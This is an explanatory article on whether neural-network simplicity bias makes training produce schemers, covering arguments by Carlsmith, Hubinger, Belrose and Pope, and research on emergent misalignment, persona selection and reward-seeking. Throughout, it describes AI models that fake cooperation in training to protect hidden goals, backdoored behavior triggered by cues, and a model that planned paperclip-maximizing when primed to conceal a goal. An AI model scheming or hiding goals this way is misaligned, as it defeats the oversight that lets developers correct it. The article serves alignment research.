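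Carlsmith also estimates how large the difference could be. If a world model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), 50-bit labels are enough to tell them apart, so an efficient system of pointers needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the intended goal's pointer is of average length and the simplest schemer's pointer is almost zero bits long, the schemer needs about 50 fewer bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

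### Fifty bits as capacity and as odds

Whether a 50-bit difference matters depends on how training favors simplicity. A simpler goal may free parameters for other uses that increase reward, which Carlsmith finds the most compelling reason to expect a preference for simplicity. If this is the only reason, the argument for schemers fails for a model with a trillion parameters, because using 50 more would have no noticeable effect on reward.

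The other possibility is that simpler models are more probable before training starts, and that training preserves the models' relative probabilities. If a model's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K), each extra bit in K halves that probability, however large the model is. The table compares the two possibilities, counting one parameter as one bit.

| Extra length of the intended goal | Share of a trillion parameters | Prior odds in favor of the schemer |
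|---|---|---|
| 7 bits | 7 in a trillion | 128 to 1 |
| 50 bits | 1 in 20 billion | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 999,999 bits | about 1 in a million | about 10^301,030 to 1 |

Carlsmith's 50 bits would take up a negligible share of a model's capacity, but they are overwhelming when treated as prior odds. Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and does not take this assumption for granted.

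The measurements of random and trained networks don't support prior odds this precise. A schemer and an honest model with a trillion parameters each would be enormously complex functions, and a 50-bit difference in description length would be a tiny fraction of either description. The simplicity-bias bound can't show which of two such functions is more probable, and in Mingard's clause networks the function with the longer formula could be far more likely.

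Carlsmith also doubts more generally that SGD's preference for simplicity extends to goals. SGD may favor simple functions because real-world patterns tend to be simple, which makes the preference useful for prediction. That explanation doesn't apply to goals because, unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no correct goals for a model to discover. Training would have to favor simple goals as a carryover from its general preference for simple functions.

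Hubinger doesn't claim to know the size of the difference either, but stresses that it matters a great deal. Designers might overcome a 10-bit disadvantage for non-schemers, or odds of about a thousand to one, with a modest change to training, but a 10,000-bit disadvantage might require them to rebuild the training process. If pointers are the only difference, the disadvantage is much closer to 10 bits than to 10,000, by Carlsmith's estimate.

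### Replacing the schemer's goal with reward

A weak preference for simplicity could also act throughout training. Richard Ngo considers a schemer that goes through a million episodes. In each one, it reasons that it has some unintended goal, that it should therefore get high reward, and that it should behave accordingly. Many other goals would lead to the same behavior, so weight decay might gradually replace the schemer's goal with a simpler one.

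Ngo suggests that the simplest change would be to drop the unintended goal and keep the desire for high reward. Even a small reduction in description length could add up over many updates, and the new model would also skip a step of reasoning. The former schemer would then be aligned if the reward perfectly captured what the designers wanted, but otherwise it would pursue reward even where they would object.

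This argument depends on a pointer to the training reward being simple to specify. One reply to Ngo is that it would be simple if the network already stored a representation of the reward in its weights, but not if the network worked out what earns reward as it went along. Another is that a planner with an unintended goal can derive "get high reward" whenever it needs to. The network would then store only the unintended goal, and replacing that with a reward goal might make the network's description longer.

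Hubinger considers it unlikely that a model would literally care about the reward signal. "Reward" could mean the result of a mathematical formula or the state of some transistors, and both are complicated to describe in terms of the model's environment. Concepts such as people and their instructions are probably more readily available to the model. But their availability also makes the intended goal easier to describe, at least when that goal is to follow people's instructions.

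### Counting goals

The idea that schemers can have almost any goal also leads to an argument that doesn't mention simplicity. Belrose and Pope quote Carlsmith's strict version of it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In this version, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward, while schemers can have a very wide range of goals. There are therefore "more" schemers that get high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select one.

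Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them all. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post, continues the debate about such arguments by discussing the claim that goals compatible with human survival occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible goals.

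Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of this argument. Its premise is that networks that generalize have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit (fit the training data but fail on new inputs) can do anything on those new inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, and the parody's conclusion is that we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

One example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, and about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets at least half of all the problems right, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

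Training can also find networks that overfit. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data, and they were usually close in parameter space to the networks that SGD normally finds.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all outcomes as equally probable if we have no reason to favor any of them. Its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. A die lands on each of its six faces equally often, but if we treated every orientation in space as equally probable, we would expect dice to land on their corners.

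### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion of the post, Hubinger objected that the parody counts functions when it should count programs or parameter settings. Suppose programs have room for a million bits, a table of memorized answers takes up 500,000, and a general rule takes up 1,000. The remaining bits can have any values without changing how the program handles the training data. Then 2^500,000 programs use the table and 2^999,000 use the rule, so a count of programs correctly predicts generalization.

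Ryan Greenblatt defended Hubinger's talk on similar grounds, pointing out that Hubinger's references to "bits" make no sense if he is counting functions. Greenblatt still found the presentation sloppy. For example, Hubinger says there is essentially only one Christ model, but the symmetries of real networks give any such model a huge number of parameter settings.

This reply defeats the parody, but it also means that counting is not a separate argument from simplicity. Counting programs gives each goal a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the goal. The number of goals matters only because it affects their total weight. In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's post, Steven Byrnes calls the two arguments two sides of the same coin. A program that contains "the goal is" and then reads whatever random bits come next is shorter than one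 that contains "the goal is helpfulness", and it also covers many different goals.

The same equivalence holds for pointers. Suppose each of the 2^50 concepts has a 50-bit pointer, and every concept except the intended one would make the model a schemer. No schemer's goal is simpler than the intended goal, but the total odds against the intended goal are about 10^15 to 1. More generally, if no pointer is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. If the intended goal has a pointer of L bits, the odds against it can't exceed 2^L to 1, however many other goals there are. A five-bit pointer, for instance, would limit the odds to less than 32 to 1.

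We would therefore need to know how long the intended goal's pointer is in a real network and whether 2^(−length) is the right weight, and we can't learn either by listing possible goals.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by reasoning that SGD should prefer an overfitting network, because it could compute a constant function outside the training set, which is simpler than computing the right answers. But that network would also need to store the training answers. For the 992 addition problems, the answers alone take about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition is much shorter. The parody leaves out most of the network's description. The original argument doesn't have this particular flaw, because a schemer can use its world model and planner to find the right answers without storing them.

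### A bias against sudden changes

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. For example, networks prefer smooth, low-frequency functions, whereas a schemer has to behave well throughout training and then change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues that it could get away with misbehaving. They also argue that scheming involves chains of if-then reasoning, which are hard to carry out if deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. Models that write out intermediate steps can carry out such chains more easily.

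Many architectures are biased toward smooth functions, but this bias may not do much to prevent scheming, because smoothness is averaged over all inputs and rare exceptions barely affect the average. If opportunities to betray the designers are rare, a schemer could be almost as smooth on average as an honest model.

The objection is stronger if the cues are subtle. A model that reacts to small differences between a test and a real opportunity needs a sharp boundary between the two, which smooth functions lack. But useful models also need such boundaries, since adding the word "not" to an instruction should change what a model does.

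Hubinger points to experiments in which researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a certain cue appeared. Further safety training removed the behavior from small models but not from large ones. This shows that large networks can learn and keep a sudden change of behavior, but critics in the discussion pointed out that it doesn't show that ordinary training would create one.

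Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. In a comment on the 2022 post, Hubinger had given an off-the-cuff estimate of about 90 percent that indefinitely scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce schemers. The evidence about simplicity is too weak to justify either estimate.

### "Maximize hydrogen"

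If training selects very strongly for simple goals, it should favor the simplest long-term goal available, whether or not that goal had anything to do with training. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins. If the model had a detailed knowledge of physics and "maximize hydrogen" were its simplest long-term goal, the argument implies that training would produce a schemer with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, partly because they ignore the path that SGD takes. Most stories about schemers involve goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold things forever.

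A defender could reply that whatever matters during training becomes easier for the model to represent or pursue. Gold would then be simpler than hydrogen for this model, even if it is more complex in physics. But the intended goal and the training reward also matter during training, so they would become simpler too. The reply therefore makes the prediction more believable but reduces the schemer's advantage in simplicity.

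Strong selection for simplicity also gives a model less reason to scheme. A schemer cooperates in training partly to protect its goal from change, but cooperation doesn't protect the goal if SGD will keep replacing it with simpler ones anyway. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger responds that a model could still cooperate in case it turns out to be the model that the inductive biases favor. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would expect this if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

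The argument holds only if the preference for simplicity is strong enough to outweigh the intended goal's importance in training, but not so strong that it eliminates every goal except the simplest. The argument doesn't show that real training falls in that range.

### Simplicity as one influence among several

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Mallen and Shlegeris give simplicity a smaller role. They describe an AI as having many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its behavior. Training strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the behavior it produces. To evaluate a possible motivation, we work out what an AI with that motivation would do and whether those actions would help the motivation keep its influence once the AI is in use.

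Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a second model that judges its work. Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible in a simplified version of this setup:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something else closely tied to keeping their influence.
- Schemers want something that influence would later help them get.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as a desire to pass tests and a desire to please the judge, that together earn the most reward.

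The intended motivation is not on the list if the reward is flawed. For example, if some of the tests are incorrect, an agent that only wants to write correct code will earn less reward than one that also passes the incorrect tests.

Because several motivations do equally well, Mallen and Shlegeris turn to what they call implicit priors, including simplicity. By this they mean the simplicity of everything the network needs to have its motivations. A single general motivation, such as wanting reward or scheming for a long-term goal, can produce the right behavior in every context, so it may take fewer parameters than a separate motivation for each context. This resembles the break-even calculation for planners and memorized rules. The reduction could be much larger than the difference of a few bits between one pointer and another.

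How much advantage a general motivation has over narrow ones depends on the training. When an AI enters a new environment where none of its narrow motivations help, but it knows what would earn reward, training strengthens a more general motivation. But developers might use only a few kinds of reward. One narrow motivation for each could then be enough, and a general motivation would have little or no advantage.

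This kind of simplicity counts against kludges, but it doesn't favor schemers over fitness-seekers, since both have general motivations. Mallen and Shlegeris list other considerations that might favor one over the other. Schemers have many more possible goals, while fitness-seekers can skip the reasoning about why reward is useful. A schemer that never does anything in training except pursue reward might also gradually lose its other goal through disuse, as Ngo suggests. The intended motivation may also have an advantage if developers describe it clearly to the model.

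Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to fully optimize behavior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the tricks that would earn more reward, so training never strengthens those tricks. For the same reason, a motivation that earns slightly less than the maximum reward, including the intended one, could still strongly influence the model's behavior.

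## From classifiers to reinforcement learning and language-model agents

Most of the evidence that neural networks favor simple functions comes from classifiers, while the arguments about goals concern agents. The experiments comparing SGD with random sampling made four assumptions that may not hold for agents:

1. Training starts from random parameters.
2. The training data are a fixed set of labeled examples.
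3. The network gives one output for each input.
4. Training continues until the error is close to zero.

An agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning usually satisfies only one of the four assumptions, the one about random parameters. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to act as an agent typically satisfies none of them.

### Random policies and smooth networks

Random parameters give a policy network a prior P(f) over policies, just as they give a classifier a prior over functions. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, came close to measuring this prior. They drew the parameters of many small policy networks at random and scored each network on standard control tasks without training it. Some did well, which suggests that a few popular benchmarks are trivial. The researchers recorded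 the scores but not the complexity of the policies, because they were studying how difficult the tasks were.

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether architectures with a stronger simplicity bias make better agents. Their SimBa architecture combines residual connections, layer normalization and RSNorm, which rescales each observation using a running average and variance. To score an architecture, they randomly initialized 100 networks with two inputs and one output, evaluated each at 90,000 points on a grid, and calculated its average frequency C, the Fourier measure that Teney and colleagues had used. The simplicity score is the average of 1/C over the 100 networks. They measured simplicity before training because an agent's data keep changing as it learns, which makes trained networks hard to compare.

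Replacing the usual network in a standard algorithm with SimBa raised the average score from 136 to 706 on seven tasks in which agents had to control simulated humanoids and dogs. The correlation between simplicity score and performance was 0.54 across 12 architectures of about 4.5 million parameters each, and 0.79 among those that included RSNorm.

Removing RSNorm raised the simplicity score but lowered performance, which doesn't fit the pattern. Lee and colleagues suspect that their measure misses RSNorm's benefit because the grid spreads inputs evenly, unlike real observations. That is plausible, but the higher correlation excludes RSNorm, the clearest exception to the pattern.

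Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that smoother networks learn simpler goals. SimBa learned to make the humanoid stand, walk or run, depending on the reward. Its score before training was the same in all three cases, so the score can't explain which goal an agent acquired. Much of the benefit also came from enlarging the critic, the network that predicts future reward. Enlarging the actor, which chooses actions, tended to make performance worse.

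Researchers can also measure simplicity in trained networks. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials to approximate a network's outputs along paths between data points, and counts the network as simpler if lower-degree polynomials are enough. Penalizing high degrees during training improved generalization on several kinds of task, including reinforcement learning. This is better evidence that simplicity helps agents than a correlation across architectures, but it still concerns the simplicity of the function the network computes, not of the goal it learns.

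### Pretrained weights as the prior

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights θ₀, so the relevant prior is over the functions the network computes with weights near θ₀.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, sampled this neighborhood by adding small random numbers to every weight. If s(θ) is a model's score on a task and ε is a random change, they define the solution density as

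δ(m) = P[s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m]

The probability that a random change improves the score by at least m rose steadily with model size in a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the improved models did better on one task and worse on others.

The density was high enough to make guess and check practical. Gan and Isola tried up to 5,000 random changes and chose each answer by a vote among the 50 best resulting models. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. The same procedure scored close to zero at every size when it started from an untrained network. Some of the improvement was superficial. On one set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

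The contents of the neighborhood depend on the pretraining data. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue curves. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves and other shapes, small random changes to the weights produced many different continuations resembling those shapes. After pretraining on lines alone, such changes produced very little variety. Without pretraining, they barely affected the curve.

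Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest why useful changes are so easy to find. They compared models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning and split the change into an average over all inputs and a remainder that varied with the input. Keeping only the average preserved 85 percent of the improvement across 17 tasks and 18 models. They then trained one vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations whatever the input. This raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA update 9.2 million.

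Describing a network that can answer science questions might take billions of numbers, but describing how to get one from a suitable pretrained model takes far fewer. This is a practical counterpart of conditional complexity.

The saving depends on what pretraining has taught the model. For arbitrary rules such as a letter cipher, which the model could learn only during fine-tuning, the average change preserved 74 percent of the improvement. Gröger and colleagues also tried to make one model write in 42 scripts at several points in its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of text, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 scripts and the constant vectors with only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors succeeded with at least 38, so further pretraining had made most of the scripts simple to add.

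### Why narrow training can cause broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice can also cause it. As in the five cells, more than one policy fits the training data. A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything.

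Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the training domain. The resulting model gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally, so the network could represent the narrow solution. But the general solution fit the training data better for a given overall size of weight change (parameter norm). It was also more stable, in that disturbing the learned weight change worsened its fit less.

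Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. If some schedule led to a narrower solution, one run should have fit the training data at least as well as another while behaving clearly better elsewhere. The differences were small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. But all the runs used the same data and fine-tuning method, so a different method might still find a narrow solution.

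Zhang and colleagues also found that, for two larger sets of test questions, the model's activations while reading a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmful its answers later became.

The general solution is simpler in one sense, because "give bad advice" is a shorter instruction than "give bad advice about medicine". But it changes the model's answers to far more questions. The comparison of norms suggests that fine-tuning favors a small change in the weights, which can have very broad effects on behavior. If fine-tuning favored the smallest change in behavior, it would produce the narrow solution.

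The constant vectors show how this could happen. A vector that pushes every input in the same direction does not need a separate mechanism to detect medical questions. However, Gröger and colleagues did not test misalignment, and later layers can make the same push affect different inputs differently.

These experiments are some of the best evidence that training favors unintended general dispositions over narrow ones that fit the data equally well. They don't show that it favors goals with short descriptions in some language independent of the model. The general solution may be easy to learn because pretraining has already given the model a concept of harmful or malicious advice. The same bias could also help designers by spreading good behavior from a few training domains to many others.

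### Selecting a character

One explanation for this effect is that pretraining teaches the model many characters and later training selects among them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting stories, speeches and online discussions requires modeling the people in them. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the user sees. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

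The selection works roughly like Bayesian updating. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model starts with three possible characters and then trains on one piece of bad medical advice.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of giving this advice | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful about everything | 989 | 0.1% | 0.989 |
| Malicious about everything | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Malicious only about medicine | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

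The malicious character's share of the total weight rises from 1 percent to 77 percent. More medical examples would rule out the careful character but leave the odds between the two malicious characters at 10 to 1. Those odds come from the pretraining data, in which people who are malicious about only one subject may be rare.

This account also explains why one way of preventing emergent misalignment works. Marks and colleagues report that the misalignment does not spread if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A helpful character would also write insecure code on request, so the examples no longer count as evidence of malice. The code is the same in both cases, so its simplicity can't explain the difference. A preference for small changes to the existing model could explain it, because a model that already follows instructions needs to change less to write insecure code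 when asked.

Marks and colleagues also argue from simplicity that once a model can simulate characters with goals, training will probably reuse that ability before it builds a new kind of agent, because reusing it is a simple way to fit the later training data. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. If they are right, the easiest goals to acquire are those of characters in the pretraining text, and "maximize hydrogen" would have little advantage from being short.

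Some of those characters have short and dangerous goals. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Hubinger's argument predicts simple long-term goals like this one, but the model may have copied it from stories about AI takeover, where maximizing paperclips is a standard goal. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in the model's later training encouraged this goal. Finding a short goal in a language model is therefore weak evidence of simplicity bias unless researchers can rule out that the model copied it.

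Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. It gave a probability of 88 percent to the outcome leading to the preferred task and 1 percent to the other. In similar tests, the pretrained model it came from typically gave near even odds. The Assistant's preferences thus affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Much longer reinforcement learning could also create goal-directed behavior that depends little on any character, as it does in chess programs that start from random weights.

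### Data that depend on the policy

An agent's actions determine which training data it gets. In the five cells, an agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right reaches a square in cell 5 after four steps. An agent that chooses each move by flipping a coin needs 20 steps on average. One that always goes left never gets there, so it has no rewarded experience to learn from.

The bias of an untrained network can therefore affect the data it later trains on. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) studies this in a toy model with very wide networks. An agent that keeps one random policy tends to travel smoothly in one direction, while an agent that draws a new random policy at every step wanders. A preference for smooth functions may help an agent reach some places quickly while leaving others unexplored.

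In language models, the source of the training data also affects which solution fine-tuning finds. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, with supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to reproduce answers from elsewhere. Both methods could reach similar performance on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The paper attributes this to how far training moves the model's output distribution from the original, as measured by KL divergence. Among the policies that solve the new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original.

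In one of their experiments, a model classified images of digits, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. Suppose a model shown an 8 answers "2" 60 percent of the time, "4" 20 percent and "3" 20 percent. It could get a perfect score by always answering "2" or always answering "4". But the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original answers "2" 75 percent of the time and "4" 25 percent, which keeps the original odds of 3 to 1. Supervised training with "4" as the only label would move the model much further.

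This resembles the Bayesian updating in the classifier experiments, except that the prior is now the model's own behavior before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning of this kind would favor motivations that the model already acts on, whether or not they are simple. However, the training method matters only because of the distribution it leads to. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, the model forgot even less than under reinforcement learning.

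### When varied environments favor reward-seeking

In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, training could strengthen explicit reasoning about how to earn reward, because such reasoning might help in many environments.

Suppose a model reasons about reward in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of a, while the rest rely on skills specific to the environment and earn b. All three numbers are between 0 and 1, and the expected reward is

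R = pa + (1 − p)b

If training adjusts the log-odds of p and b, ln(p/(1 − p)) and ln(b/(1 − b)), in the direction that increases R, it initially changes them at these rates:

- Reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(a − b)
- Local skill: (1 − p)b(1 − b)

Reward-seeking becomes more common only if it earns more than the local skill, so a has to be larger than b. Even then, the local skill can improve too quickly for reward-seeking to become common. If p = 0.001, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, reward-seeking grows at a rate of about 0.0003, while the local skill improves at about 0.16, more than 500 times as fast. The local skill will probably earn as much as reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes common.

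Training on more environments can change this if lessons from one carry over to the others. Suppose a lesson about reward-seeking carries over at half strength, while local skills don't carry over at all. With n environments, the rate for reward-seeking is then multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)/2, and it equals the rate for local skills at about 1,070 environments. If the model starts out reasoning about reward in 1 percent of its attempts instead of 0.1 percent, about 106 environments are enough. Equal rates at the start don't guarantee that reward-seeking will become dominant, but adding environments favors it, and fewer are needed if pretraining has already made such reasoning fairly common.

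This calculation doesn't involve description length. Reward-seeking gains its advantage by transferring between environments, and other patterns can transfer just as well. For example, "work out what the user wants and do it" is also useful in many environments, and it would have the same advantage wherever it earned the same reward. Training on a variety of environments therefore favors general motivations over narrow ones, but it favors reward-seeking over the intended motivation only if reward-seeking earns more, transfers better or is more common at the start.

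The model is also very crude. It divides attempts into two kinds, although a real attempt can combine reasoning about reward with local skill, and it ignores the computation that the extra reasoning requires. Researchers would need to measure p, the rewards and the amount of transfer in real training runs before using the model to make predictions.

### Rewards short of the maximum

In the classifier experiments, each function either fit the training data or did not, and simplicity bias only affected which of the fitting functions the network learned. In reinforcement learning, policies earn varying amounts of reward, and agents often stop improving well below the maximum. Training may therefore produce a simpler policy even though it earns less reward, or a more complex one because the simpler policy earns too little.

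*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this trade-off. It defines the complexity of a policy as the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = Σ p(s) p(a|s) log₂[p(a|s)/p(a)]

A policy's complexity here is the average number of bits that an agent's action reveals about its state. An agent that acts the same way in every state has zero complexity. In two small grid worlds, a stronger penalty on complexity produced simpler policies that earned less reward, because they relied on actions that were common across states and made less use of the current state.

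Suppose each episode in the five cells consists of a single decision, and the green square is to the agent's left in one episode out of 100. "Always go right" makes the correct choice 99 percent of the time and has zero complexity. "Go toward the green square" is always correct and has a complexity of about 0.08 bits. If a correct choice earns a reward of 1, any complexity penalty above about 0.12 per bit makes "always go right" the better policy overall. A simplicity bias could therefore preserve a proxy even when it occasionally leads to the wrong choice in training.

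However, mutual information is a limited measure of simplicity. For a deterministic policy, it equals the entropy of the actions, so if all 20 states are equally likely, "go toward the green square" scores as no simpler than the irregular policy. In the original four training states, both named policies always go right and score zero, so a penalty calculated on those states couldn't favor either.

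### Written reasoning

A language model that reasons in writing makes many passes through its layers before it answers. Each pass produces one token, which the model adds to its input for the next pass. If the model has 60 layers, producing one token takes 60 layers of computation in sequence. Writing 10,000 tokens allows up to 600,000 layers in sequence, because each token can depend on the ones before it.

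This makes some functions much easier to compute. Parity, for example, is hard to learn in a single pass, but a model can work through the bits one at a time and write down whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For 1011001, it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and the last digit is the answer. Each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so a network that can learn functions of two bits can learn the step. The full parity function still has the highest possible sensitivity.

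A bias toward simple functions at each step does not imply a bias toward simple behavior overall, because a short rule applied thousands of times can produce a very complicated policy. Program length is therefore a more relevant measure for reasoning models than for ordinary classifiers, though accumulating errors still limit how many steps a model can complete reliably. If each step is correct 99.9 percent of the time and the model never corrects itself, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time.

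Written reasoning makes it easier for a short goal to guide complicated behavior, since the weights don't have to store a separate response for every situation. It also lets a model write down a goal from the prompt and refer back to it for the rest of the task. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same weights and prompt can lead to reasoning about reward in one attempt and about the user's wishes in another.

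## Measuring the complexity of a trained agent's policy or objective

To test whether training favors simple policies or simple goals, researchers have to measure the complexity of both in trained agents. The two need different methods because an observer can record an agent's policy, at least in the situations the agent encounters, but has to infer its goal. No method computes Kolmogorov complexity, so every estimate depends on the form of description used.

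### Compressing the actions

The most direct way to estimate a policy's complexity is to record the agent's actions and measure how small a file compressor can make the list. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) made this part of training. Its agent controls simulated bodies and loses reward in proportion to how much each new action lengthens the compressed record of its recent actions. The compressor, LZ4, replaces any stretch that has occurred before with a reference to the earlier copy. Because the actions are continuous numbers, the researchers first multiply them by 100 and round down. Coarser rounding would make the same movements look simpler.

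On eight control tasks, this agent matched or beat the standard algorithm it extends, probably because walking and running repeat the same movements. But compressed length describes how an agent reaches its goal, not what that goal is. In one maze, all the agents had the same target, and the shortest path repeated the same steps up and to the right. Agents that favored compressible sequences took that path, an agent with a penalty on individual actions went all the way up and then right, and the standard agent took several different paths.

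Saanum and colleagues also tried replacing the compressor with a network that learned to predict the agent's actions. They point out that a powerful enough predictor could also learn complicated sequences, which would then count as simple. One could correct for this by adding the predictor's description length to the measured complexity.

The result also depends on which levels the agent plays. Suppose the five-cell agent starts each episode in the middle cell, with the green square at one end, and makes two moves. Ten episodes then produce 20 actions. The table lists the Lempel–Ziv complexity of those actions for four ways of placing the square.

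| Square's cell in the ten episodes | Always go right | Go toward the green square |
|---|---|---|
| 5 every time | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 every time | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 and 1 in turn | 4.3 | 17.3 |
| 5, 5, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 5 | 4.3 | 28.1 |

The policy "go toward the green square" is the same in every row, but its score ranges from the lowest possible value to nearly the irregular string's 30.3. In the last row, the compressor mostly encodes the irregular order of the levels, which the agent's actions copy. The top row has the opposite problem, since two different policies produce identical actions. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) points out that two agents can perform the same sequence of actions even if one policy is far more complex than the other.

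### Learning to predict the policy

To avoid charging the policy for the irregularity of its surroundings, an observer can encode the actions given the agent's observations. Prequential coding does this with a student model that learns as it goes. The student predicts each action from the observation, pays log₂(1/p) bits if it gave the actual action probability p, and then trains on the answer. If p_i is the student's prediction before the ith example and p_N its prediction at the end, the policy's estimated description length is

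L ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/p_i(a_i | s_i) − log₂ 1/p_N(a_i | s_i)]

The formula gives the area between the student's learning curve and its final level of error. Marty and colleagues used it for image classifiers. Retraining after every example would take too long, so they retrained from scratch at a few increasing dataset sizes and used each student to encode the whole next block. This tends to overstate the length, because the student doesn't learn within a block. If the student is still improving when the data run out, the formula leaves out what the student has yet to learn.

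A student could give "left" and "right" equal chances in any state it hasn't seen, and afterward repeat the action it saw there. Each new state adds one bit, so every deterministic policy for the five cells has a length of 20 bits, however regular it is. A second student, whose only input is whether the square is to the left or right, needs two bits for "always go right" and two for "go toward the green square", and can't learn most other policies. On the four training states, each of these two policies takes four bits with the first student and one bit with the second.

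Prequential length measures complexity relative to a student. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can contain any prior knowledge, and that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to learn. For a language-model agent, the length would roughly measure what fine-tuning had to add if the student started from the same pretrained weights. With an untrained student, it would also include the information needed to learn the language.

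### Shrinking the network or the update

Another approach is to delete weights from the trained network as long as its actions stay the same, then count the weights that remain. This approximates the number of parameters the policy needs. The count should include the positions of the surviving weights, which take about eight bits each to record if 10,000 out of a million survive.

Pruning finds a small network but not necessarily the smallest, and it preserves behavior only on the inputs that researchers check. Suppose a network computes "go toward the green square", and researchers prune it while checking only the four training states. A single positive output bias, which computes "always go right", passes that check. Pruning could remove everything except that bias, and the researchers would then have measured the complexity of the wrong policy.

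For a fine-tuned model, researchers can look for the smallest change to the original weights that reproduces the new behavior. The size of that change approximates the policy's complexity given the pretrained model, but it depends heavily on the form of the update. For example, Gröger, Wen and Brbić added constant vectors to each layer, which worked about as well as LoRA with far fewer parameters, so the LoRA parameter count would have greatly overstated what the improvement required. Two updates can also reach the same accuracy while giving different answers, so a fair comparison would have to match the individual answers.

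These counts are also too coarse to detect a 50-bit difference between two goals, the size Carlsmith estimated. The 40,000 numbers in the constant vectors take 640,000 bits at 16 bits each.

### The length of a fitted reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make an observed behavior optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in this form in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes them as saying that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. The length of the fitted reward function could serve as an estimate of the goal's complexity.

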